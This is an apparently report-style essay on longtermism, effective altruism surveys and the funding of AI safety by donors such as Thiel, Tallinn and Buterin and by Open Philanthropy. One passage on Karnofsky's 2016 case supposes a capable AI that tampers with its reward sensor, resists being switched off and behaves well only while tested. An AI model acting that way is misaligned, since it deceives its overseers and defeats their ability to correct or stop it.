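People who held these views had no name for them and usually called themselves something like "people interested in x-risk reduction". The phrase was clumsy, and it was inaccurate because a person can worry about extinction without caring much about the distant future. Ord was writing a book on existential risk, so he and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith began looking for a better term. MacAskill proposed "longtermism" in October 2017, as he recounts in his post *Longtermism* (2019).

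He first defined it as the view that the value of our actions depends most on their effects on the very long-run future. He later called this "strong longtermism" and kept "longtermism" for the milder view that improving the long-run future is *a* key moral priority. He expected the milder view to win wide support and the strong one to meet resistance. The milder view leaves room for other priorities, such as fighting malaria, so accepting it doesn't commit anyone to putting AI first.

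Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at about one in ten, far above his figures for asteroids or nuclear war. Readers who accepted those estimates had a reason to focus on AI in particular rather than the far future in general. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* followed in August 2022. It opens, according to a critical review in The Philosopher, by asking readers to imagine living every human life in order, most of them still to come. Musk endorsed the book, and The Conversation's *Longtermism* described a "barrage of media coverage". Three months later FTX collapsed, and with it the Future Fund, which had made grants on longtermist grounds.

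### The calculation, with and without future people

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) quantified the argument in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. For comparison, they used insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

Greaves and MacAskill assumed at least a 0.1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe as bad as extinction within a century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Together, these assumptions mean that the $1 billion would cut the risk by at least one in 100,000. A $100 gift is a ten-millionth of that sum, so it would cut the risk by one in a trillion. They then multiplied this by the number of future lives at stake. Their main estimate is 10<sup>24</sup> lives. Their most restricted estimate, 10<sup>14</sup>, allows 10 billion people a century for a million years and assumes that humanity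 never leaves Earth or creates conscious machines.

The final column below applies the same method to the roughly 8 billion people alive today, which Greaves and MacAskill do not do.

| Lives saved per $100 | 10<sup>24</sup> future lives | 10<sup>18</sup> future lives | 10<sup>14</sup> future lives | Only people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 | 0.008 |
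| Preventing pandemics that cause extinction | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 | under 0.00001 |
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 | under 0.00001 |
| Bednets (near-term effects) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

AI safety is the only one of the three long-term projects that beats bednets on the restricted estimate, but it also has the least evidence behind it. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth and what it costs to look for them, whereas Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence for AI safety.

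With these inputs, the case for AI safety over bednets depends entirely on future generations. AI safety saves 4,000 times as many lives as bednets on the restricted estimate, but only about a third as many if future generations are not counted.

That result changes if the risk is higher. Greaves and MacAskill chose 0.1% to be cautious, and report that experts tend to put the risk between 1% and 10%. In one survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 5%. At a 1% risk, the estimate for people alive today rises from 0.008 lives saved per $100 to 0.08, about three times the figure for bednets. At 5%, it rises to 0.4, or 16 times the bednet figure. A donor who accepts the researchers' median can therefore put AI safety ahead of bednets without giving any weight to future people.

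The comparison still makes AI safety look somewhat better than it should, because many people alive today would die of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century, and bednets mostly save young children, who have more years to lose than the average person. The weakest assumption is that $1 billion prevents 1% of catastrophes. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus and spent under $30 million a year on it, and they called this neglect crucial to their argument. By Manifund's count, funders expected to give many times as much in 2026, so the next $1 billion probably does less good than the first would have.

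### Objections and replies

Karnofsky complained in 2010 that arguments like this one resembled Pascal's Mugging. In Greaves and MacAskill's version, the choice is between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>). They consider this problem one of the most likely reasons their argument might fail.

One reply is that refusing such gambles has strange consequences too. Suppose someone is offered a long series of bets, each slightly less likely to pay off than the one before but with a far larger prize. If they take the first bet and refuse the last, they must at some point turn down an arbitrarily large increase in the prize because of a tiny drop in the odds. Beckstead found both positions hard to accept, had no solution, and recommended continuing to use inconsistent principles "tastefully".

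The other reply is that the probabilities aren't so small. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and wearing a helmet to reduce that risk isn't considered fanatical. On the paper's figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, which is ten times higher. But a $10,000 gift has only a one-in-ten-billion chance, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that their reply is less clear for individuals. It suits a large foundation better than the small donors who kept the Singularity Institute going. It also assumes that someone can estimate the chance of success, which Karnofsky had doubted.

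Another worry is that nobody knows how their actions will affect the distant future, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of a medieval longtermist, who might well have paid to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and never thought of science. They answer that people can only act on the information they have, and that it would be too pessimistic to think AI safety research is as likely to do harm as good.

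This is a better answer to general ignorance than to specific reasons for expecting harm. The Singularity Institute's staff and Matthews had both worried about speeding up AI. Where such a danger exists, a donor has to estimate it, and the size of the future doesn't help, because multiplying by 10<sup>24</sup> scales a grant's possible harm and possible benefit equally.

The table also depends on the assumption that it is good to create happy people. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction is then terrible for those who die in it, but the loss doesn't include future generations, because people who never exist lose nothing. Bostrom had considered this view in 2003 and estimated that each living person would lose about 40 years of life in a sudden extinction, which makes it comparable to poverty or disease and "not completely dominating".

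Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI differs from asteroids here, because an AI that seized power might fill the galaxy with other minds, and a dictator who used AI to hold power for ever might rule over a huge population. A great many beings would then exist whatever anyone did now, and safety work would affect how well they lived. Mogensen argues similarly in *What does the future ask of us?* that the long-run future can matter overwhelmingly even to someone who sees no moral reason to create happy people but strong reasons not to create miserable ones. These replies work only for some catastrophes. If AI killed everyone and left behind machines that felt nothing, nobody would live badly, and a person-affecting donor would again count only the people who died.

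Many critics objected mainly to what the philosophy seemed to imply about people in need now. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, pointed out that effective altruism had begun with global poverty and factory farming. Beckstead had written in his thesis that he now considered suffering on factory farms much less important, compared with other problems, because relieving it would do little to shape the far future. In *Against Longtermism*, the blogger vmasrani took an earlier draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper to mean that people should ignore any consequences within the next 100 to 1,000 years.

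The 2021 version gives some protection to people living now. It compares only the benefits that a donor can achieve without doing net harm in the near future, and it denies that near-term benefits are small in themselves. It also rejects atrocities committed for the sake of the future. But a donor who gives to AI safety instead of bednets harms nobody in this sense, even though children die whom the nets would have saved. The paper therefore answers the charge that longtermism permits cruelty, but not the complaint that it neglects people living now.

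It is unclear how much neglect longtermism would require. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, point out that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view. The next dollar may do the most good in AI safety while very little is spent there, but this doesn't show that society should move a large share of its resources there.

### What the surveys found

Surveys of effective altruists began before the word longtermism existed. Respondents to the 2014 survey could back several causes, and 579 supported work on poverty while 332 supported work on AI risk (Gaensbauer 2015, *What Cause(s) Do You Support?*). The 2015 survey reached 2,904 people, of whom 2,352 called themselves effective altruists. Poverty was the top priority for 37% (Cundy 2016, *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*).

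Poverty stayed in first place for the rest of the decade. *EA Survey 2019 Series* reports that climate change came second and AI third among the 1,687 people who named at least one top priority in 2019. But Rethink Priorities, the research group that runs the survey, found in its 2019 analysis that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining the movement, and that 54% of these had moved towards the long-term future and existential risk. That is nearly a quarter of all respondents, so the change did not come only from new members with different views. The survey would have missed people who disliked the new direction and left.

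Since then respondents have rated each cause on a five-point scale, from deserving no resources to being the top priority. In late 2022, with about 3,000 responses, poverty and AI risk had the highest ratings, with biosecurity close behind. In *EA Survey*, Elsey and Moss also asked whether respondents agreed that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, a view close to strong longtermism. Of those who answered, 46% agreed and 37% disagreed, with relatively few in between.

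By 2024, when about 1,850 people answered the survey, AI risk had caught up with global health and poverty. Pedersen and Moss found in *EA Survey 2024* that 35% called AI risk a top priority and 30% said the same of global health and poverty. Respondents could give several causes the highest rating.

The averages conceal a large difference between people who described themselves as highly or considerably engaged in effective altruism and everybody else.

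| | More engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: gave their highest rating only to causes classed as longtermist, such as AI risk | 47% | 26% |
| 2022: gave it only to near-term causes, such as poverty | 13% | 31% |
| 2024: average share of resources for longtermist causes | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| 2024: average share for near-term causes that help people | 29.6% | 45.8% |

Spending time in the movement may have persuaded people, or those who already cared about AI may have found more reason to stay. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the members most likely to run organisations and advise donors were also the most likely to favour AI, so money could move towards AI faster than average opinion did.

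### AI safety without longtermism

Between 2022 and 2024, support for work on AI risk rose, while agreement with the longtermist statement fell slightly, by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. This suggests that AI safety was gaining support for reasons other than longtermism.

The most likely explanation is that people came to expect advanced AI sooner. In 2015 Carey had cited forecasts that put human-level AI decades away. A reader of the 2024 results remarked that many effective altruists now saw AI as a danger within 10 years, and asked why anyone would still call it a longtermist cause. Most victims of a catastrophe that soon would be people already alive, so a donor who puts the risk at a few per cent can make the case using the last column of the table. Advocates who argue this way do not have to defend a view about trillions of unborn people or persuade anyone that creating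 happy lives is good. MacAskill had noted in his 2019 post that someone who thought extinction likely enough this century could support the work for the present generation's sake. By 2025 the careers group 80,000 Hours had made AI its main focus, citing the chance that advanced AI would arrive within years.

The survey team replied to the reader that people who rated AI safety highly gave almost twice as large a share of resources to the "Longtermist" category. This is weak evidence because the category's label included global catastrophic risks. Anyone worried about AI for any reason would probably have chosen it. The team also found that people who agreed with the longtermist statement gave AI a markedly higher priority, which is stronger evidence that the older argument still mattered to many of them.

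The two justifications can also lead to different advice. Someone who wants to maximise the total number of good lives should accept almost any delay that makes AI safer. Bostrom pointed out that someone who cares only about people already alive has to weigh the danger of catastrophe against the number of them who will die of old age before advanced technology can save them.

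## The individual donors who paid for early AI risk work

A few rich individuals accepted the case for work on AI risk before any large foundation did. Their donations, and much smaller ones from thousands of other people, kept the first organisations going. MIRI's finances are the easiest to follow, because it publishes a list of its larger donors.

### MIRI's contributors

MIRI's *Top Contributors* counts 4,813 contributors from the organisation's founding to April 2026. It names fewer than 200 of them, because it lists only donors who have given at least $5,000 and want the recognition.

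| Donor | Listed total | Main gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $15,925,143 | Mostly four grants between 2016 and 2020 |
| Vitalik Buterin | $5,411,216 | Cryptocurrency, in 2017 and 2021 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $3,372,000 | Grants from a fund that Tallinn finances |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1,631,447 | Personal gifts, from the winter of 2010–11 |
| Thiel Foundation | $1,627,000 | Gifts up to 2015 |

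Every donor in the table except Thiel has been active in the past five years. Their totals include matching funds, so some of the money may appear under two names.

The ranking also understates the importance of the early donors. The Thiel Foundation gave an average of about $160,000 a year over ten years, when the institute was spending roughly $500,000 a year. Buterin gave more than three times as much in total, but mostly in 2021, when MIRI had other big supporters.

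The list omits one of those supporters. In *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), MIRI thanked an anonymous cryptocurrency investor who had given $1.01 million in 2017 and had now donated tokens that MIRI sold for $15,592,829. Together the two gifts exceed Open Philanthropy's listed total.

Several of the larger donors first heard of MIRI through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Nate Soares, who worked at Google when he attended his first MIRI workshop in 2013, is listed as donating $33,230. He became the organisation's executive director in 2015.

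### Peter Thiel

Thiel co-founded PayPal and made the first outside investment in Facebook. By his own account, he got involved with futurist causes around 2003, when people who talked about advanced AI were mostly hopeful. In the winter of 2005–06 he offered to match up to $100,000 in gifts to the Singularity Institute, and he joined its board of advisers in February 2006. He or his foundation kept giving until 2015.

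Peter Thiel wanted technology to move faster. Fortune's *Peter Thiel's contrarian strategy* (2014) described him as a donor who "crafts his gifts to make a point" and reported that his foundation had given $350,000 to a company that grew leather from animal cells. In a talk at the Oxford Union, transcribed in *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), he remembered Yudkowsky's institute as a group that favoured rapid progress with a little care. When he got back in touch with people there around 2015, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI forward. He said the institute had gone "from transhumanism to Luddite", and he took a despairing post by Yudkowsky in 2022 as confirmation.

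MIRI's tax filings partly support his account. Until 2006, MIRI gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". From 2013, it gave its purpose as ensuring that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence went well, and listed building such a system last among the means, to be done "as necessary". But Yudkowsky was already worried about AI before Thiel's matching offer, so Thiel was never funding people who thought the technology was safe.

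Thiel spoke at the first Effective Altruism Summit in 2013 but later drifted away from the movement. In an August 2024 podcast, quoted in *Thiel on AI and Racing with China*, he said of effective altruists that "this time around they are winning the arguments". Two months later, in an interview published as the Hoover Institution's *Part II*, he said that the Antichrist would probably present himself as a great humanitarian, a philanthropist, "an effective altruist". In a September 2025 lecture, quoted by SpaceDaily from recordings, he described the Antichrist as a Luddite, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that an essay Thiel co-wrote in 2026 cast climate activists and AI safety researchers as people who help the Antichrist without knowing it, a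 milder view of their motives.

Thiel's underlying argument does not depend on the theology. He told the Hoover interviewer that people who are frightened enough of catastrophe will accept a world government that nobody could leave and that would have to watch everyone to stop them from programming AI. He agreed that new technologies are dangerous, but thought a society without growth was even more dangerous because people would fight over a fixed amount of wealth. *EA as Antichrist*, an explanation of his views for effective altruists, adds that he expects AI to matter about as much as the internet did in the late 1990s.

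The argument depends heavily on that last estimate, because someone who accepted Ord's one-in-ten chance of an existential catastrophe from AI would give up a good deal of growth to reduce it. The argument also targets regulation, whereas Thiel's own money had mostly supported research and public discussion at the institute, which need no world government. Lichtenberg notes that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate his companies. The resemblance doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to examine it closely.

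### Jaan Tallinn and the university institutes

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, made his money as a co-founder of Skype. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, traces his concern to his early investment in the AI company DeepMind. But in a conversation with Karnofsky published nine years earlier (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn said the Singularity Institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. His account is better evidence because it is first-hand and from much nearer the time. He and another donor, Edwin Evans, had also just helped to fund the institute by matching up to $125,000 of donations that winter.

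Karnofsky asked Tallinn what the institute had produced. Tallinn said he knew little of its research, and that its main contribution was pointing out the problem. He wanted it to build tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut down an AI if it behaved in ways its makers didn't expect. He vouched for the staff's intelligence, drawing on his own experience as a programmer. When Karnofsky suggested that a capable team should be able to sell useful software along the way, Tallinn compared himself to someone with a terminal disease, who cares whether the cure works and not whether it has other uses. He put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits.

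Dario Amodei, who was also on the call, was unconvinced. Tallinn had spoken of defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or one quite different from what they imagined, and that the steps they thought would defuse it might set it off. The terminal-disease comparison doesn't address this objection, because even a dying patient with good reason to try an unproven treatment needs some reason to think it is more likely to help than to harm.

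Given this uncertainty, Tallinn said the world needed many more groups that took safety seriously than the two to five he knew of. He later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University and the Future of Life Institute in the Boston area, and became a prominent donor to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Kahn names Musk as another funder of the Oxford institute but does not give a sum for either man.

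The Singularity Institute contributed to this growth. Timelines credits its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with a "key causal role" in getting Tegmark interested and in the creation of the Future of Life Institute. The conference began in 2006, a few months after Thiel's matching offer. The early donors' money may therefore have had more effect by drawing in other founders and donors than by funding research, although nobody knows how many of them would have taken up the subject anyway.

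Unlike Thiel, Tallinn has kept funding work on AI risk, and since 2019 he has also given through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2018 and 2020 he also funded work on problems in existing systems, such as bias and lack of transparency, by giving the London company Faculty AI cryptocurrency then worth about $750,000. He argued that being able to see why a system reaches its decisions would also make smarter-than-human systems safer to use.

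### Elon Musk

Musk was another early investor in DeepMind. Kahn says that this experience first alarmed Musk about AI and that Bostrom's views also influenced him. In 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, according to the EA Forum's page *Elon Musk*. That was about six times what the Thiel Foundation gave MIRI in total. The money paid for a research competition, which the institute's *Finances* calls the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety.

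Musk also worried about dangers other than AI. He has said that he intends about half his money for problems on Earth and half for a settlement on Mars, so that life would survive a meteor strike or a third world war. In 2021 he committed $100 million to a prize for removing carbon dioxide from the air, ten times his gift for AI safety. He also backed OpenAI at its start, when its founders meant it partly as a counterweight to Google and DeepMind, so some of his money went into building the technology he feared. In March 2023 he joined experts in calling for a pause in AI development, and InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* cites that campaign in its references.

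### Vitalik Buterin and the coins he never asked for

Buterin, the inventor and co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, was giving to MIRI by 2017. His $763,970 in ether, Ethereum's currency, was the largest donation to that winter's fundraiser. In 2021 he had far more to give, because the creators of joke currencies such as Shiba Inu had sent him their coins as a publicity stunt, assuming he would never sell. At their peak the coins were worth about $13 billion on paper.

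That May he began to sell some and give others away. *How effective altruists influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate* credits a few members of the movement with influencing his choices. He gave 13,292 ether to GiveWell, 1,050 to MIRI, and Shiba Inu coins with a market price of $1 billion to a Covid relief fund for India. The Future of Life Institute received what it calls a "large and unconditional donation".

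It is hard to say how large the gift was. The quoted price of a coin is what someone recently paid for a small amount, and a seller with a big share of the supply soon runs out of buyers at that price. Fortune (2021) reported that after the gift for India, Shiba Inu fell by 33%, and two other joke currencies that Buterin had donated fell by 44% and 57%. A holding of Shiba Inu priced at $1 billion before the drop would have been worth about $670 million after it, even if the charity had sold none of it.

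Politico's headline in March 2024 described the Future of Life Institute as the little-known group that "got $660 million", while CoinDesk (2026) called Buterin's gift a $1 billion war chest. Neither headline distinguishes the coins' value when he gave them from the cash the institute raised by selling them. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* shows the American charity with only $6.35 million in total assets in 2024, so most of the money must have been spent or held elsewhere by then.

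The gifts to MIRI are easier to value. MIRI received $15.6 million from selling the anonymous investor's tokens. Buterin's 1,050 ether was worth $4,378,159 when MIRI announced the gift, though Fortune's valuation of another 500 ether, published the same day, implies a figure closer to $3.8 million. MIRI's contributor list appears to use the higher figure, since its total for Buterin equals that amount plus the roughly $1 million he had given before.

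By March 2026 Buterin was publicly uneasy about the Future of Life Institute, having raised his concerns privately several times. CoinDesk reported that the institute had moved away from the approach he believed in and was spending hundreds of millions of dollars in ways that made him uncomfortable. He also praised some of its recent work, including research on how to keep AI from concentrating power, so he objected to the institute's methods but was still interested in AI risk. He had given the money without conditions and could do little beyond voicing his objections.

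### What dependence on donors did to the work

A university scientist who wants a government grant usually has to persuade other specialists first. The Singularity Institute only had to persuade people like Tallinn, who judged it by talking to the staff. Not needing specialists' approval was probably necessary at the start, because few of them took the subject seriously enough to review it, but it also removed a check on the work. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its research private by default, and in December 2020 it announced that the work it had begun in 2017 was going slowly and that it needed to change course. Donors who gave between those dates had little way to find out for themselves how the work was going.

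Donors had less influence over MIRI's research than over which organisations existed. MIRI moved away from building AI, against Thiel's preference, while his foundation was still funding it. Tallinn, by contrast, helped to found two institutes.

The clearest cost was unstable income.

| MIRI fundraiser | Raised from donors | Number of donors |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.5 million | Over 300 |
| 2018 | $951,817 | 348 |
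| 2019 | $601,120 | Over 259 |
| 2025 | $1,802,437, plus $1.6 million in matching funds | About 350 |

Between 2017 and 2019 the amount MIRI raised fell by three-quarters, although the number of donors changed much less. Buterin had given nearly a third of the 2017 total. MIRI attributed the decline partly to lower cryptocurrency prices, a change in American tax law and its new secrecy, which made its research harder to judge. Some former donors had also stopped giving because they had left well-paid jobs to work on AI risk themselves.

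Under the terms of the anonymous investor's 2021 gift, MIRI could spend no more than $2.5 million of it in each of the next four years, with the rest available in 2025. In December 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that nearly a third of the direct donations arrived on the last day, and that the total, even with matching funds, was little more than half the target. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave $10 million, more than five times what the 350 or so donors had contributed.

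## How Open Philanthropy chose, made and expanded its AI grants

The $10 million that Moskovitz gave MIRI was much less than he and Tuna had already spent on AI risk through Open Philanthropy. In 2015, AI was a minor part of the organisation's work. By September 2026 the organisation, renamed Coefficient Giving, expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI in a single year.

### From GiveWell Labs to Coefficient Giving

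Open Philanthropy began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures. The new project could consider any cause, while GiveWell recommended charities with strong evidence behind them. The partners renamed it the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, and it separated from GiveWell in 2017.

Open Philanthropy's staff investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, pays for most of them. The couple intend to give away the vast majority of their wealth in their lifetimes. Open Philanthropy stayed separate from the foundation because it hoped to advise other donors too, but it spent its first decade mainly helping the couple give more. In 2024, other donors still supplied only about 15% of the money it raised or directed, according to its *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026)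 reports that they supplied just over $200 million of a total above $1 billion in 2025.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 to advertise its work with other donors, since a coefficient multiplies the quantity next to it. It turned its programme areas into funds that outside donors could pay into. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over the previous two years, mostly to global health. The AI grants therefore probably depended on Good Ventures even more than the organisation's grants as a whole did.

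### The case for AI in 2016

After changing his mind about AI risk, Karnofsky applied Open Philanthropy's three tests to it in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. His argument concerned transformative AI, which the organisation defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He thought there was at least a 10% chance of it arriving within 20 years, by 2036. He held this estimate with "moderate robustness" and was much more confident that the chance was at least 1%.

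Karnofsky considered two dangers when judging the importance of AI risk. Someone might misuse transformative AI to gain power or build weapons, or a highly capable system might pursue a badly specified goal and cause a catastrophe by accident. He thought such an accident was unlikely overall, because people would take precautions. He gave job losses less weight because they would probably come gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others. A problem with a 10% chance of becoming relevant has to be ten times as important as a certain one to deserve equal priority, and he thought the stakes were high enough to more than make up for the uncertainty.

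AI risk passed the neglectedness test more easily. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a separate write-up with the same title, had found that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had only about $1 million a year. Musk, the largest private donor, was turning his attention to OpenAI. Most of the groups in the field had ties to effective altruism and little contact with mainstream AI researchers.

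Karnofsky's biggest doubt had been tractability. He had expected AI methods to change so much before transformative AI arrived that early safety research would be useless. A one-in-ten chance of arrival within 20 years weakened that objection, because existing methods might still be in use. He had also learned of problems that researchers could start on at once. For example, a system that learns to play a video game treats the score as its reward. A more capable system operating in the world might discover that it could tamper with the sensor that reports its reward, and then resist being switched off. It might behave well in every test and do this only after its release. Even if work on such problems produced no solutions, funding it would increase the number of people able to work on later problems.

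He listed his reservations in the same post:

- The forecast of transformative AI rested on limited information, some of which he couldn't publish.
- Open Philanthropy might be in an "echo chamber" with its advisers and the effective altruists.
- Publicity might encourage exaggerated reporting and premature regulation.
- AI companies and researchers might do all the necessary work without philanthropic money.
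- Planning for such a distant and poorly understood danger might be futile.
- Catastrophic accidents might turn out to be easy to prevent.

To test his views, Open Philanthropy asked to speak with 35 AI researchers outside its circle and spoke with 25. It looked especially for sceptics and found fewer than it expected. But a few prominent researchers it suspected were highly sceptical declined to talk, and most of those it spoke with had not thought much about the subject. The conversations are therefore weak evidence that the field supported the plan.

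The staff had treated the 2015 open letter less carefully in the earlier write-up. They saw a reason to take the danger more seriously if the signatories really thought loss of control was worth researching, but they also counted the experts' inattention as a reason for concern if the signatories didn't think so. That inattention would have shown only that the question was neglected.

The forecast has held up well. Alexander Berger, now the chief executive, worked on global health for most of his career at Open Philanthropy and doubted that AI was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. In 2026 he wrote that people who expected advanced AI soon had predicted its progress much better than he had. The worry about backlash also looks well founded. Berger wrote in 2025 that an early version of a Californian AI safety bill had mobilised some thoughtful opponents, and he wondered whether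 safety advocates had made avoidable mistakes.

### From proposal to payment

An AI grant can start in three ways, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026. Someone may apply, often in response to a published call for proposals. An existing grantee may come up for renewal. Or the staff may decide that the field lacks a certain organisation, look for a founder and help them get started. The third way takes far more staff time per dollar, but Coefficient Giving has been moving towards it because it was getting no good applications for some of the projects it wanted.

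The staff use calls for proposals to set out what they want. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, for example, accepted short expressions of interest from individuals and organisations anywhere and typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years.

A staff member, the grant investigator, then examines the proposal. In global health, the investigator can often estimate how much good a dollar does, but nobody can measure how much a grant lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe. For AI grants, the staff therefore choose intermediate goals and use judgement to compare and rank proposals. They also record forecasts of what a grant will achieve, which lets them check their judgement later.

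Approval has become much quicker. A typical grant now needs the active agreement of only one person besides the investigator, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Twelve days after the first conversation, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received approval for $10 million to start an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving.

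Open Philanthropy's public grant records are usually short. One entry lists a two-year grant of $264,666 to the University of Oxford, the project leaders, and the purpose, which was to protect advanced AI systems from theft. It doesn't include which alternatives the staff turned down or what they predicted.

The shortage of staff has lasted longer than any shortage of money. In 2016 Karnofsky described the decision to prioritise AI as a bet with senior staff time more than with money. Ten years later, according to the recruitment post, a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and money often sat unspent when a job went unfilled.

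### How the money is divided between causes

Karnofsky presented the choice of AI as hits-based giving, in which a funder makes many risky grants, expecting a few large successes to justify the rest. In a hypothetical case, a funder makes ten grants of $1 million, each with a one-in-ten chance of doing $30 million worth of good. The grants cost $10 million in total and their expected value is $30 million, but there is a 35% chance that all ten fail.

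A hundred such grants would almost certainly include a success if each succeeded or failed independently, but the outcomes of AI grants are more closely linked. If transformative AI were a century away, or if Open Philanthropy had misunderstood the danger, most would fail together.

Coefficient Giving's favourite examples of hits include MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. It was a side project run by students when Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000 in 2019, and its first group under the MATS name had five fellows. It now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Funders pick such examples after seeing the results, so MATS is evidence that a small speculative grant can succeed, but not of how often such grants do.

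Open Philanthropy used worldview diversification, reserving money for several worldviews it found plausible, to limit how much its giving depended on any one set of beliefs. A worldview here means a combination of moral and factual assumptions, such as longtermism or a preference for well-tested ways of helping people alive today. A donor who simply picked the cause with the highest expected value might give everything to AI. Klemin (2025), in *Coefficient Giving Newsletter*, lists worldview diversification and hits-based giving among the concepts essential to the organization's grantmaking.

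The staff try to set budgets within a cause, and sometimes between causes, so that the last dollar does about as much good wherever it is spent. No calculation determines how much each worldview gets, and Berger acknowledges that some of those decisions still take money from one worldview to give to another.

So far, the growth in AI spending hasn't come at the expense of global health. Open Philanthropy directed $87 million to charities recommended by GiveWell in 2024, and the commitment for 2026 is $1 billion. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) raises the total for the three years from 2026 to $4.5 billion. Good Ventures can expand both causes at once because it is speeding up its giving overall. Its diversification would face a harder test if its total budget shrank.

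### How much went to AI each year

Grilo (2022), in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, analysed the 107 grants filed under potential risks from advanced AI in the public database and fitted a straight line to the yearly amounts from 2015 to 2021. The line implies an average of about $31 million a year in 2020 dollars, or roughly $216 million over the seven years, though annual amounts varied widely around the line.

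Some sources also give low figures for later years. Longterm Wiki's page *Coefficient Giving* gives a total of $336 million for AI safety from 2017 to 2024, about 12% of all grants, and the wiki puts 2023 at roughly $46 million. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counts $63.6 million for 2024, while Coefficient Giving's own figure for that year is $168 million.

| Year | Amount | What it counts |
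|---|---|---|
| 2015–2021 | About $31 million a year on average | Grants filed under AI risk in the public database, in 2020 dollars |
| 2023 | About $46 million | AI safety research and governance, according to Longterm Wiki |
| 2024 | $63.6 million | AI safety grants, in an outside count |
| 2024 | $168 million | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building |
| 2025 | $324.3 million | Grants from the main AI fund in the public database |
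| 2025 | $351 million | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building |
| 2025 | About $400 million | Public grants from the main AI fund and a second fund for catastrophic risks |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion, expected | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building |

The gap for 2024 probably comes mostly from field-building grants. A separate team made many of them, and its programmes also covered other catastrophic risks, so someone searching the database for AI grants could easily miss them.

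The $336 million total can't be right under the broader definition. If $168 million of it were for 2024, only $168 million would remain for the previous seven years, which is less than Grilo's line implies for 2015 to 2021. Mixing definitions also distorts estimates of growth. The outside count of $63.6 million for 2024 and the estimate of $400 million for 2025 suggest a sixfold rise, whereas Coefficient Giving's own series slightly more than doubled. That series is the best guide to recent growth because it uses the same description for all three years.

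The expansion was abrupt. Extending even the straight line to 2025 gives only $105 million, less than a third of what the main AI fund gave that year. In March 2026 Berger still warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but in August alone Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to this work, about as much as in all of 2025.

### What the money paid for

Technical research made up little more than a quarter of these commitments in 2024 and nearly half in 2025, if Coefficient Giving used the same definitions for its technical safety figures as for its totals.

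| Commitments | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety research | $46 million | $157 million |
| Security and field-building, by subtraction | $122 million | $194 million |
| Total | $168 million | $351 million |

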